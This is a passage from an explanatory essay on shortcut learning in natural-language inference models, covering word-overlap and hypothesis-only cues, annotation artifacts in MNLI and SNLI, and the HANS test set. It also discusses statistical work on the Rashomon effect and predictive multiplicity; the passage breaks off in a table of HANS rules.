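# Right answers for wrong reasons: shortcuts in language understanding and the Rashomon effect

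## The inference task and three ways two models can match

Natural-language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or leaves open another sentence, the hypothesis. For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", because the hypothesis has to be true if the premise is. A reader reaches the label "entailment" by working out who paid whom. A model can reach it without doing so, by answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, as it does here.

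The pair comes from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which separates the two routes by swapping the roles in the premise. "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words as before, so the overlap rule still gives entailment for "The actor paid the judge", but that answer is now wrong. Testing a model only on the first pair would not show which route it took.

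The same difficulty arises with whole benchmarks. Two models can earn the same score on thousands of sentence pairs in different ways, and the score alone does not show the difference. This is an example of what the statistician Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called the Rashomon effect, the existence of many different but about equally good models. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of one killing.

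### Labels, training and held-out tests

Much of the research on this question uses MNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) took premises from ten kinds of English text, including fiction, telephone conversations and travel guides. A crowdworker read each premise and wrote three new sentences: one definitely correct about the situation, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction pairs. For the pairs reserved for evaluation, four more workers each chose a label, and the majority label was used. Individual workers matched the majority label 88.7% of the time, so even people sometimes disagree about the right label.

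Some of that fuzziness comes from the everyday standard the workers applied. In strict logic the swapped pair is neutral, since the judge and the actor may have paid each other. But most readers would take the premise to imply that the actor did not pay the judge, which points to contradiction. HANS, the 2019 test set built around pairs like this, avoids the dispute by merging the two labels into "non-entailment".

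*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) gives one MNLI pair for each label. "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him". "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". A speaker who lives in Carrollton may or may not have a house there, so "I have a house in Carrollton" is neutral. If we merge neutral and contradiction as HANS does, the overlap rule labels all three pairs correctly. This is not very surprising, because crowdworkers tend to produce an entailed sentence by removing words from the premise, according to *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022).

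Williams and colleagues had a good reason for treating NLI as a test of understanding. They argued that extracting the meanings of sentences is almost the only difficult problem a model must solve to succeed at the task. This argument holds only if no easier rule earns a similar score.

The main models in this research learn in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, on large amounts of unlabelled text. BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google presented in *BERT* (2018), trains partly by predicting words hidden from it. In fine-tuning, researchers add a small output layer that scores each label, then continue training the whole network on labelled pairs. BERT reached 86.7% accuracy on MNLI this way, compared with about 36% for always giving the most frequent label.

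Fine-tuning involves chance, because the new layer starts from random weights and the training pairs arrive in random order. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so changing it gives a different run of the same procedure. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, measured how much this matters for the larger version of BERT, in which the new layer holds 0.0006% of the 340 million weights. On RTE, an inference dataset with only about 2,500 training pairs, they ran the procedure 625 times and changed only the seeds. The best run scored 77.3%, compared with about 70% in earlier publications for the same model, while some runs did hardly better than always giving the same answer. Part of the gain is luck, because they chose the best run using the same data they scored it on. Even so, the spread between runs shows that a single run is a poor guide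 to what a training procedure produces.

Researchers compute these scores on held-out data, which is not used in training, because a model could get full marks on its training examples by memorising them. Test accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the model labels correctly. MNLI reserves 20,000 pairs for development and another 20,000 for the final test. The final test labels are not public, so many papers report accuracy on the development pairs.

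Held-out data are usually in-distribution, meaning they come from the same process as the training data. Du and colleagues write this as P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), where X is the input and Y its label. Test data are out-of-distribution when the two probabilities differ. A dataset can differ from the training data in one respect but match it in the respect that matters, as MNLI shows. Only five of its ten kinds of text appear in training, and half of the evaluation pairs come from the other five. The strongest model that Williams and colleagues tried scored 72.3% on the familiar kinds and 72.1% on the unfamiliar ones. These similar scores may not reflect robust generalization, because crowdworkers wrote all the hypotheses under much the same instructions. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspect that the crowdsourcing method, more than the kind of text, makes counterexamples to the overlap rule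 scarce. If so, the rule is about as useful on an unfamiliar kind of text, such as fundraising letters, as on a familiar one, such as travel guides.

### Shortcuts and inductive bias

The overlap rule is a shortcut, meaning that it gives right answers on the usual data but is not a valid way of doing the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which made the term common, defines shortcuts by their effects, as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions.

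Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A model could sort these pictures correctly by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, because the moons are smaller. All three rules also work on new pictures with the same arrangement, so such pictures can't show which rule a model uses. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes to other places, a simple network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had relied on location. Nothing in the training pictures favours shape, though people would call it the right rule. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that which rule counts as valid depends on what people intend the task to be.

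Inductive bias is whatever leads a model to learn one rule rather than another when both fit the training data. It includes the model's architecture, the quantity that training minimises and the method of minimising it. In the stars-and-moons case, a different architecture alone could have changed the result. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same operations at every position in an image, could not have taken the location shortcut.

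### Three grades of sameness

To say that two models "perform the same" can mean at least three things, in rising order of strictness:

- (a) They have equal scores but give different answers on some test items.
- (b) They give the same answers throughout the test but different answers elsewhere.
- (c) They give the same answer to every input but compute it differently.

An invented example with two rules illustrates these. The overlap rule outputs "entailment" if every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. The role rule identifies the main verb of each sentence, who did it and to whom, and outputs "entailment" only if all three are the same in both sentences. The table uses the two merged labels.

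| Pair | Premise | Hypothesis | Right answer | Overlap rule | Role rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | entailment | entailment | entailment |
| 2 | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The doctor visited the banker. | non-entailment | non-entailment | non-entailment |
| 3 | The artist called the senator. | The senator slept. | non-entailment | non-entailment | non-entailment |
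| 4 | The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | non-entailment | entailment (wrong) | non-entailment |
| 5 | The lawyer knew that the banker shouted. | The banker shouted. | entailment | entailment | non-entailment (wrong) |
| 6 | The banker ran. | Someone ran. | entailment | non-entailment (wrong) | non-entailment (wrong) |

With all six pairs as the test, both rules score four out of six but differ on pairs 4 and 5, which is grade (a). Comparing the rules item by item exposes the difference, and this only requires keeping the individual answers. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) calls such disagreement between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity and shows that accuracy limits it. Two models can disagree about an item only if at least one of them is wrong about it, so two models that are each right 90% of the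 time disagree on at most 20% of items. In general, if the reference model has error rate R and its rival has an error rate of at most R + ε, they disagree on at most 2R + ε of the data. The paper also gives an example that reaches the limit, with four simple classifiers that are each right on 75 of 100 points, any two of which disagree on 50. As both models' scores approach 100%, the share of items on which they can disagree approaches zero, which rules out grade (a).

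A perfect agreement score does not rule out grade (b). Without pairs 4 and 5, the two rules agree on all four remaining pairs, including the one they both get wrong, so no analysis of those answers can tell the rules apart. That takes a different test set, and somebody has to suspect where the rules differ before they can write it. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, warn that high agreement on one set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that out-of-distribution inputs tend to amplify differences. Finding no difference on a new test is weaker evidence than finding one, since the next test might still reveal a difference.

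For grade (c), consider two programs that both carry out the overlap rule. One goes through the hypothesis word by word and stops at the first word missing from the premise. The other makes an alphabetical list of the words in each sentence and checks whether the premise's list contains the hypothesis's list. They agree on every possible sentence pair, so no test set can tell them apart. Erasing the alphabetical lists halfway through can, because only the second program breaks. Researchers can try something similar with a neural network by replacing some of its internal values with those from another input and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Such experiments are needed because of an asymmetry that Klabunde and colleagues describe. If two networks give different outputs, their internal values must differ somewhere, unless the final layer explains the whole difference, but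 similar outputs do not imply similar internal values.

Real examples of grade (c) are hard to find because nobody can check every possible sentence. The closest case comes from small simulated environments, where exhaustive checking is feasible. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several networks to choose actions by imitating the same expert data, with a different seed for each network. A verification program then recorded every transition, with its probability, across all the relevant states each network could reach. Some networks behaved identically in all these states but differed in which features of the situation most affected their outputs. This is still grade (b), because the networks agreed in the original environment but not everywhere outside it. Combinations of them coped better with a changed environment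 than individual networks did, and combining them by vote could have made no difference if they had agreed on every input.

Gross and colleagues use "Rashomon effect" only for models with identical predictions. Breiman's definition, which *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes, requires only "about the same minimum error rate". Readers therefore can't tell from the name alone which grade an author means.

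The phrase "right for different reasons" can mislead in a similar way. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, use the term decision-basis multiplicity for equally accurate models that give the same answer to the same input but rely on different features. The term applies to one input at a time, so it is not the same as grade (c). If one model's answer depends on word overlap and another's on who did what, some change to the sentences will flip one answer but not the other, and the models will disagree on the changed pair. A difference in features can go undetected by every such test only if it never changes a label. This is possible because labels are coarse. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two classifiers with identical yes-or-no answers that put the same case's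 risk at 9.3% and 40%.

Apicella and colleagues detect different features with attribution methods, which score each part of an input for its relevance to the answer. They state that reporting a difference in these scores is not a causal claim about a model's internal computation.

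## From 2001: statisticians find many equally good models

*Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001) describes two ways of learning from data. Both picture nature as a black box that turns inputs, such as a patient's test results, into an outcome, such as survival. Statisticians in the first culture assume a form for the contents of the box, such as a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. They estimate the weights from data and use those weights to draw conclusions. Those in the second culture treat the contents as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts the outcome well. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and argued that the field relied on it far too heavily.

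Breiman had come to the second approach during thirteen years as a consultant. In one project for the US Environmental Protection Agency, he tried to detect chlorine in compounds from their mass spectra, which record the weights of a compound's fragments. He ended up with a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. It was right 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. Another project, to predict the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables, failed because the final equations gave too many false alarms. In both projects he set part of the data aside and judged the model by how well it predicted that part.

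### The case for predictive accuracy

Breiman starts by observing that conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, and apply to nature only if the model behaves like nature. The most direct check is to compare the model's outputs with nature's on the same held-out inputs, which works for any kind of model.

The usual alternative was a goodness-of-fit test, which gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the data are compatible with a model. Breiman once simulated data with seven inputs and a controlled amount of nonlinearity, and found that standard tests did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. When tests are this weak, many models pass, and a yes-or-no answer can't rank them. Two statisticians could fit different models to the same data, see both pass, and draw different conclusions about how nature works.

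Breiman's best evidence comes from a dataset of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each patient. Predicting survival for everyone would be wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard model of the first culture, was wrong 17.4% of the time, and judging by its weights, variables 7 and 11 seemed the most important. With those two alone, its error rose to 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everyone. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees grown with random variations, was wrong only 12.3% of the time. To see which variables mattered to the forest, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time among held-out patients and measured how much the error rose. It rose most for variables 12 and 17. With either one alone, the forest had an error of 14.3%, and with variable 12 alone, logistic regression had an error of 15.7%,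 lower than with all 19 variables.

So the more accurate model revealed a variable that the less accurate one had obscured, and the finding held up in a different kind of model. Breiman concluded that higher accuracy is associated with more reliable information about how the data arose, and that analysts should first find an accurate predictor and then try to understand it. The sample is small, and the gap between the two models is about eight patients, but the argument doesn't depend much on the exact gap. An analyst who never measured accuracy would not have known that the logistic regression was barely better than always guessing the same outcome, and might have reported variables 7 and 11 as the causes to investigate.

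In the same example, variables 12 and 17 are highly correlated, and a forest that uses either one has an error of 14.3% on the original patients. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to choose one forest over the other. If the correlation broke down at another hospital, however, the two forests would give different predictions. Breiman's case for accuracy does not extend to such a hospital, because the theory behind it assumes that all cases come from the same distribution.

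Breiman called ties like this the Rashomon effect. His simplest example is a linear regression that may use only five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. In the three such equations he wrote out as an illustration, only one variable appears more than once. He could also get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error by removing a random 2–3% of the training data. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. This was an early version of the seed experiments later run on BERT.

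Breiman's own remedy was to combine many competing models into one, as a random forest does. The combined model is more stable and often more accurate, but it doesn't show what the good models have in common or where they differ.

### The Rashomon set and the importance of a variable

To answer that, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, made the whole collection of good models their object of study. The definition needs a class of models H, a reference model h0 and a tolerance ε. The risk R(h) of a model is its expected loss on new cases, for example its error rate. The Rashomon set then consists of every model whose risk is at most ε above the reference model's:

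{h in H : R(h) ≤ R(h0) + ε}

If the reference model is wrong 20% of the time and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in H that is wrong at most 21% of the time. The set therefore depends on the choice of reference model, ε and H. It excludes any model outside H, however accurate.

Fisher and colleagues measure how much a model depends on a variable by scrambling that variable, much as Breiman did, and dividing the loss after scrambling by the loss before. They call this ratio model reliance. A value of 1 means scrambling makes no difference, and a value of 2 means it doubles the loss. They then find the lowest and highest reliance in the Rashomon set, a range they call model class reliance. If the top of the range is low, no good model depends much on the variable, and if the bottom is high, every good model depends on it heavily.

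In the hepatitis example, a forest that uses only variable 12 has a reliance of 1 on variable 17, while a forest that uses only variable 17 depends on it completely. If the tolerance admits both forests, the range for variable 17 starts at 1 and extends well above 1. The range correctly shows that the variable is useful but dispensable, which neither forest would show by itself.

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They could not inspect the tool, so they studied models that predict its scores, using records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. For race and sex together, the range was 1.00 to 1.56. For age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony, it was 1.77 to 3.61. Good imitations of COMPAS can therefore leave out race and sex, but they all rely on the second group of variables.

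To draw a conclusion about COMPAS itself, they had to assume that their class contained a good model that relied on these variables as much as the real tool does. They also acknowledge that prior convictions can be a proxy for race, because arrest rates differ between groups, so a low figure for race does not rule out indirect dependence on it.

A range of this kind for word overlap on MNLI would show whether a model needs the shortcut to score well on that dataset. A lower end close to 1 would mean that it doesn't, and a high lower end would mean that it does. But finding the two ends means searching the entire Rashomon set, which Fisher and colleagues could do only for simpler model classes, such as linear models. They left neural networks as an open problem.

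### Counting conflicting predictions

Someone who has been refused bail may care less about which variables matter in general than about whether an equally good model would have decided differently. Marx and colleagues define predictive multiplicity with this in mind. A prediction problem has it if some model in the Rashomon set disagrees with the baseline model h0 on at least one case in the training data. They measure its severity in two ways:

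- **Ambiguity** is the share of cases on which at least one rival disagrees with the baseline: (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h0(xᵢ)].
- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of cases on which any single rival disagrees with the baseline: maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h0(xᵢ)].

Here n is the number of cases, h ranges over the Rashomon set, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. Discrepancy is calculated with the same rival for every case, while ambiguity can use a different one for each, so discrepancy is never larger than ambiguity.

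Suppose a baseline model and four rival models predict the yes-or-no labels of ten cases. Because there are only two labels, a rival disagrees with the baseline exactly where one of them is right and the other is wrong.

| Model | Wrong on cases | Error rate | Disagrees with h0 on cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| h0 | 1, 2 | 20% | – |
| h1 | 1, 3 | 20% | 2, 3 |
| h2 | 3, 4, 5 | 30% | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| h3 | 2, 6 | 20% | 1, 6 |
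| h4 | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 40% | 7, 8 |

With a tolerance of ten percentage points, the Rashomon set contains h0, h1, h2 and h3. Each of cases 1 to 6 has at least one rival that disagrees with the baseline, so ambiguity is 60%. The rival h2 disagrees most often, on five cases, so discrepancy is 50%, the most that the limit of 2R + ε allows here. Doubling the tolerance adds h4 and raises ambiguity to 80%, but discrepancy stays at 50%. With zero tolerance, only h1 and h3 remain as rivals, ambiguity falls to 40%, and discrepancy falls to 20%.

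Both measures can be just as high on real data. Marx and colleagues computed them for linear classifiers on eight datasets about defendants and released prisoners in the United States. In the COMPAS data on rearrests, they allowed competing models to be at most one percentage point less accurate than the baseline. Discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity was 44%, so for 44% of people the prediction depended on which of these models was chosen. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets. It also differed between racial groups, and in the data on violent rearrests it was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people.

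The baseline model for predicting rearrests was wrong about a third of the time, so the limit on disagreement was loose. Two BERT models that are each wrong on 13.3% of MNLI pairs could disagree on at most about 27% of them.

Marx and colleagues used integer programming, which can search every linear classifier within the tolerance. When they instead trained 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings and compared only those, ambiguity on the rearrest data was 10% and discrepancy was 7%. A sample of models can show that predictive multiplicity exists, but it may greatly understate its extent.

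### Agreeing for different reasons

Ambiguity and discrepancy don't measure decision-basis multiplicity, meaning differences in what models base their predictions on. For example, two hepatitis models may both predict that a patient will survive, one because of variable 12 and the other because of variable 17. This doesn't increase either measure, because both count only conflicting predictions.

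In September 2026, Apicella and colleagues published an experiment that measured both kinds of multiplicity in the same networks. They used three tabular datasets (spoken letters, handwritten digits and artificial waveforms) and two image datasets (clothing and everyday objects). For each dataset, they trained four pools of 100 networks that differed only in their random choices. The first pool varied only the starting weights, the second only the order of the training data, and the third only dropout, which temporarily switches off random parts of a network during training. The fourth varied all three. They then kept the networks whose accuracy was within a set margin of the best in their pool, trying margins from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

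To compare the features, they took pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input. They scored each network's features with an attribution method and calculated what share of the top-scoring features the two networks had in common. If two lists of 20 features share eight, the overlap is 40%. They repeated this with four attribution methods and with lists ranging from the top 5% to the top 25% of features.

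On the tabular data, varying the starting weights usually produced the fewest networks within the tolerance, because accuracy varied more from run to run. Yet these networks disagreed most about individual cases, and their attributions overlapped least. Varying the data order or dropout gave larger sets of more similar networks. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how different they are. The source of randomness mattered much less on images, but the reason is unclear because the image networks also had a different architecture. Disagreement could still be substantial, with ambiguity reaching roughly 50% on the everyday objects, which the networks classified with about 86% accuracy.

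The attribution results should be read more cautiously than the disagreement results. Anyone can check whether two predictions conflict, but attribution methods can give different scores even for the same network and input. All four methods showed similar trends, so the effect of starting weights is unlikely to be specific to one method. But the paper cautions that attribution scores are not claims about internal computation, so low overlap between two networks' scores does not show that the networks compute differently.

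### Why there are so many good models

*Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) divides the causes into statistical, structural and procedural ones. The practical difference between them is what it would take to remove each one.

The statistical causes of the Rashomon effect are limited and noisy data. A sample can't reliably distinguish two models whose true risks are close. In standard learning theory, the gap between a model's observed and true risk is at most on the order of √(d/n), where d measures how flexible the class of models is and n is the number of examples. Four times as much data halves this bound. With unlimited data, the uncertainty about which model is best disappears.

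Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove structural causes. One is that the loss may have several separate minima, as it typically does for neural networks. Another is that the data may lack the information needed to choose between models. Suppose X and Z are correlated overall, but not among cases with the same value of Y. X may cause Y, which causes Z, or Y may cause both X and Z. Both accounts fit the observations perfectly, but they have different implications for whether changing X would affect Z. An experiment could settle this, whereas further observations of the same kind would fit both accounts.

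Some structural differences between models are harmless. If we reorder the units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, the weights look different but the network computes the same function. A layer of only ten units has more than 3.6 million such orderings, so we learn little about whether models behave differently by counting different sets of weights.

Procedural causes are choices that model builders make, such as stopping training early, using an algorithm that doesn't find the best solution, or restricting the class of models. For instance, the lasso, a form of regression that favours equations with few variables, tends to pick one variable from a correlated group more or less arbitrarily. Better algorithms or broader classes could in principle reduce this kind of multiplicity. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (*Systemizing Multiplicity*, 2025) point out that developers make some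 of these choices deliberately, some by convention, and some, such as the seed, without knowing the effect.

More data thus addresses only the statistical causes. It can show which model is truly best, but if the tolerance stays fixed, any model whose true risk is within that tolerance of the best model's remains in the Rashomon set. The categories overlap. Breiman's small network had 32 solutions because its loss had many minima, a structural cause, but the starting weights determined which minimum each run reached, a procedural cause.

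Shortcuts belong mainly with the structural causes. In the example of stars and moons, location and shape would still be equally good predictors after a million more pictures with the same arrangement. Parikh also classes underspecification as structural, meaning that training does not determine which of many equally accurate models it returns. Ganesh and colleagues reviewed 80 papers on multiplicity. They list differences in out-of-distribution performance as one form of multiplicity and cite the BERT experiments by McCoy, Min and Linzen as an example.

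### Choosing a simple model from the set

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) see multiplicity more as an opportunity than a problem, because a large Rashomon set probably contains a model that is both simple and accurate.

They assume that every complex model has a simpler one within some distance δ, just as a shallow decision tree can approximate a deeper one. If 50 non-overlapping balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set, each ball contains at least one simple model, the one close to its centre. Because the balls don't overlap, these models are all different. The set therefore contains at least 50 simple models that are nearly as accurate as the best complex one.

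Rudin and colleagues illustrate this with data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, where the task is to predict whether someone will default on a loan. An eight-layer neural network was right 72.2% of the time, and a decision tree with seven leaves, small enough to print on a page, was right about 72% of the time. The table shows how much four other models from their comparison rely on three variables.

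| Model | Test accuracy | Reliance on external risk estimate | Reliance on recent credit inquiries | Reliance on revolving debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The accuracies vary by about two points between test samples, so the models are about equally accurate. But scrambling the revolving-debt variable raises the loss of logistic regression by 23% and doesn't change the loss of the additive model. An analyst with only one of these models could easily mistake its reliance on a variable for a fact about borrowers. A lender with several models can choose one that people can check, or one that treats groups more fairly, while losing little or no accuracy. For some simple classes of model,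 such as small decision trees, algorithms can now list the entire Rashomon set, so users can search it for a model that suits them.

This contradicts Breiman, who held that accuracy and simplicity generally conflict. Forests beat single trees on all ten of his datasets, sometimes by a wide margin. The disagreement is partly about algorithms, because Breiman grew his single trees with CART, a 1980s method that picks one question at a time without considering the whole tree. According to Rudin and colleagues, CART rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, so his comparison probably made simple models look worse than they are.

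The rest of the disagreement may be about the kind of data. Rudin and colleagues make their case mainly for noisy tabular data, such as records used to predict loan defaults, reoffending or illness. Noise makes it easy to overfit, so analysts tend to choose simpler classes of models, in which a larger share of the models comes close to the best. Breiman's results partly fit this. On his diabetes data, the forest was wrong 24.2% of the time and a single tree was only 1.1 points worse. On letter recognition, the forest was wrong only 3.4% of the time and the tree was nine points worse. His data on types of glass are an exception, since error rates were high but the gap was still more than eight points.

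Rudin and colleagues note that the Rashomon set can be extremely small when a complicated function determines the labels without noise. For text and images, they recommend neural networks that exploit the structure of such data. Their argument therefore gives little reason to expect a seven-leaf tree to match BERT on MNLI.

Researchers also cannot list BERT's Rashomon set and pick out the models that avoid the overlap rule. Parikh still lists describing such sets efficiently for deep networks as an open problem. Researchers can train the same network repeatedly and compare the results, but the resulting models may be much more alike than the full set of good ones, a risk Marx and colleagues found in their 1,100 regressions.

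## 2018 to 2019: shortcuts in inference datasets and the HANS test

Researchers can check whether a particular shortcut would score well on MNLI, even though nobody can list all the good models for it. In 2018, three papers tested the crude shortcut of ignoring the premise. An example in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) shows why this ought to fail. The hypothesis is "Two children are swimming in the pool". The premise "Two boys are swimming in the pool" entails it, "Two women are swimming in the pool" contradicts it, and "Two girls are playing basketball" does neither. If the label depends on the premise in this way, a classifier given only hypotheses should do no better than always choosing the most frequent label.

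### Guessing the label without the premise

Such classifiers did far better than that. The table shows their accuracy on MNLI and its predecessor SNLI, a collection of 570,000 pairs whose premises are photo captions.

| Classifier | What it sees | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | nothing | 34.3% | 35.4% |
| Tsuchiya | single words of the hypothesis | 63.3% | – |
| Gururangan and colleagues | single words and pairs of neighbouring words | 67.0% | 53.9% |
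| Poliak and colleagues | the whole hypothesis, in order | 69.0% | 55.5% |

The second and third of these classifiers come from Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, and Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. On SNLI, a neural network that processed the hypothesis's words in order scored only about six points higher than a classifier using word counts, so most of the useful information is in individual words. The two classifiers scored 52.3% and 55.2% on the five kinds of text left out of MNLI's training data, almost as high as on the kinds included in it. The clues therefore have little to do with the kind of text, and their most likely source is the way crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses.

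Gururangan and colleagues call these clues annotation artifacts and trace some of them to the instructions for SNLI, which gave workers one example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". The entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", which replaces "dogs" with a more general word and drops the number. The neutral hypothesis, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", adds a purpose. The contradictory hypothesis was "The pets are sitting on a couch". Workers then wrote thousands of sentences following the same patterns. "Animal", "outdoors" and "at least" became signs of entailment, while "because" and adjectives such as "tall" or "sad" became signs of a neutral pair.

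A quick way to write a contradiction was to negate something, so "no", "never" and "nothing" are clues to that label in MNLI. Another was to say that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity in a photograph. In the SNLI hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues analysed, "sleeping" occurs 108 times, and 88% of those sentences are contradictions. "Nobody" occurs 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Cat" is also a clue, probably because the photographs show many dogs.

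A hypothesis's length also helps predict its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer, which fits the workers' habit of deleting words from the premise. Only words from the premise appear in 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, compared with 0.2% of the others. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) suggests that workers may have reused the premise's words to save effort. The overlap rule thus comes from the same writing habits as the cue words.

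No single word accounts for much of this. Of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in MNLI, the most common occurs in only 7.6% of contradictory hypotheses. A classifier reaches 54% accuracy by combining many weak clues, and their number makes them hard to remove. Gururangan and colleagues note that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mainly in neutral and entailed pairs, so it would become a clue to those labels instead.

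Tsuchiya ran the same word-counting classifier on SICK, a smaller dataset that also describes everyday scenes. Its creators derived the sentences from existing captions with handwritten rules instead of asking workers to invent them. The classifier scored 56.7%, exactly what it would get by always guessing the most frequent label. This contrast supports the explanation that the shortcut comes from workers' writing habits.

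Poliak and colleagues tested a classifier that saw only the hypothesis on ten datasets. On six, it did better than always guessing the most frequent label, including some in which nobody had written hypotheses to fit a given label. In one of these, the hypotheses state properties of things in the premise, and the classifier scored 86.6%, more than any published model that used both sentences. It correctly accepted the claim that experts were sentient and rejected the claim that a campaign was. These judgments require only ordinary knowledge about the world, so a good score without the premise does not always mean that a dataset rewards an invalid rule.

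### Whether trained models ignore the premise

A hypothesis-only score shows that a dataset contains a shortcut, but not that a model trained on both sentences uses it. To test whether models do, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had labelled incorrectly. The best of three leading models scored 77.0% on MNLI overall, 87.6% on the easy pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts and that researchers had overestimated the field's progress.

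The gap is suggestive, but hard pairs may also be hard for other reasons, such as disputed labels. Copying the hypothesis-only classifier's answers would score 0% on those pairs, so the model that scored 64.1% must have got something from the premise.

Removing the premise at test time is a more direct check, but the results differ between models. Tsuchiya trained a recurrent network on full SNLI pairs, then replaced every premise word with a symbol for an unknown word. The network still scored 54.1% overall and 66.0% on the easy pairs, so it had learned to answer from the hypothesis. When *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) removed the premises from MNLI, BERT fell to 35.5%, no better than always giving the most frequent label. BERT may still rely on the artifacts in normal use, because a missing premise is unlike anything in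 its training data, and its answers to such inputs may be a poor guide to its answers to ordinary ones.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) avoided this problem by editing the premise instead of deleting it. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, then rewrote the premise so that a different label became right. For instance, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, in which a girl walks an ox in a green field. In the edited premise, the girl sits on the ox as it crosses the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows.

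RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture and about ten times as much pretraining text, was right on about 73% of 300 edited SNLI pairs, while a word-counting model that saw both sentences was right on 16%. RoBERTa therefore used the premise in most cases, even where the hypothesis strongly suggested another label. Its accuracy was lowest, at 42%, when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailed one. In the broader experiments of *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), some models still relied on part of the input, depending on the task and the dataset.

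The artifacts are still in the data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) got 54.3% on MNLI with a new hypothesis-only classifier in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, a study of whether such cues still help large language models.

### Three rules and 30,000 test pairs

Editing premises works because the shortcut and the valid inference then lead to different labels. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues had built a much larger test on the same principle, called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). They guessed which specific shortcuts a model trained on MNLI might have learned, then wrote sentence pairs on which each shortcut would give a particular wrong answer. HANS targets three shortcuts, each of which answers "entailment" under a different condition.

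| Rule | Answers "entailment" if | A pair it gets right | A pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
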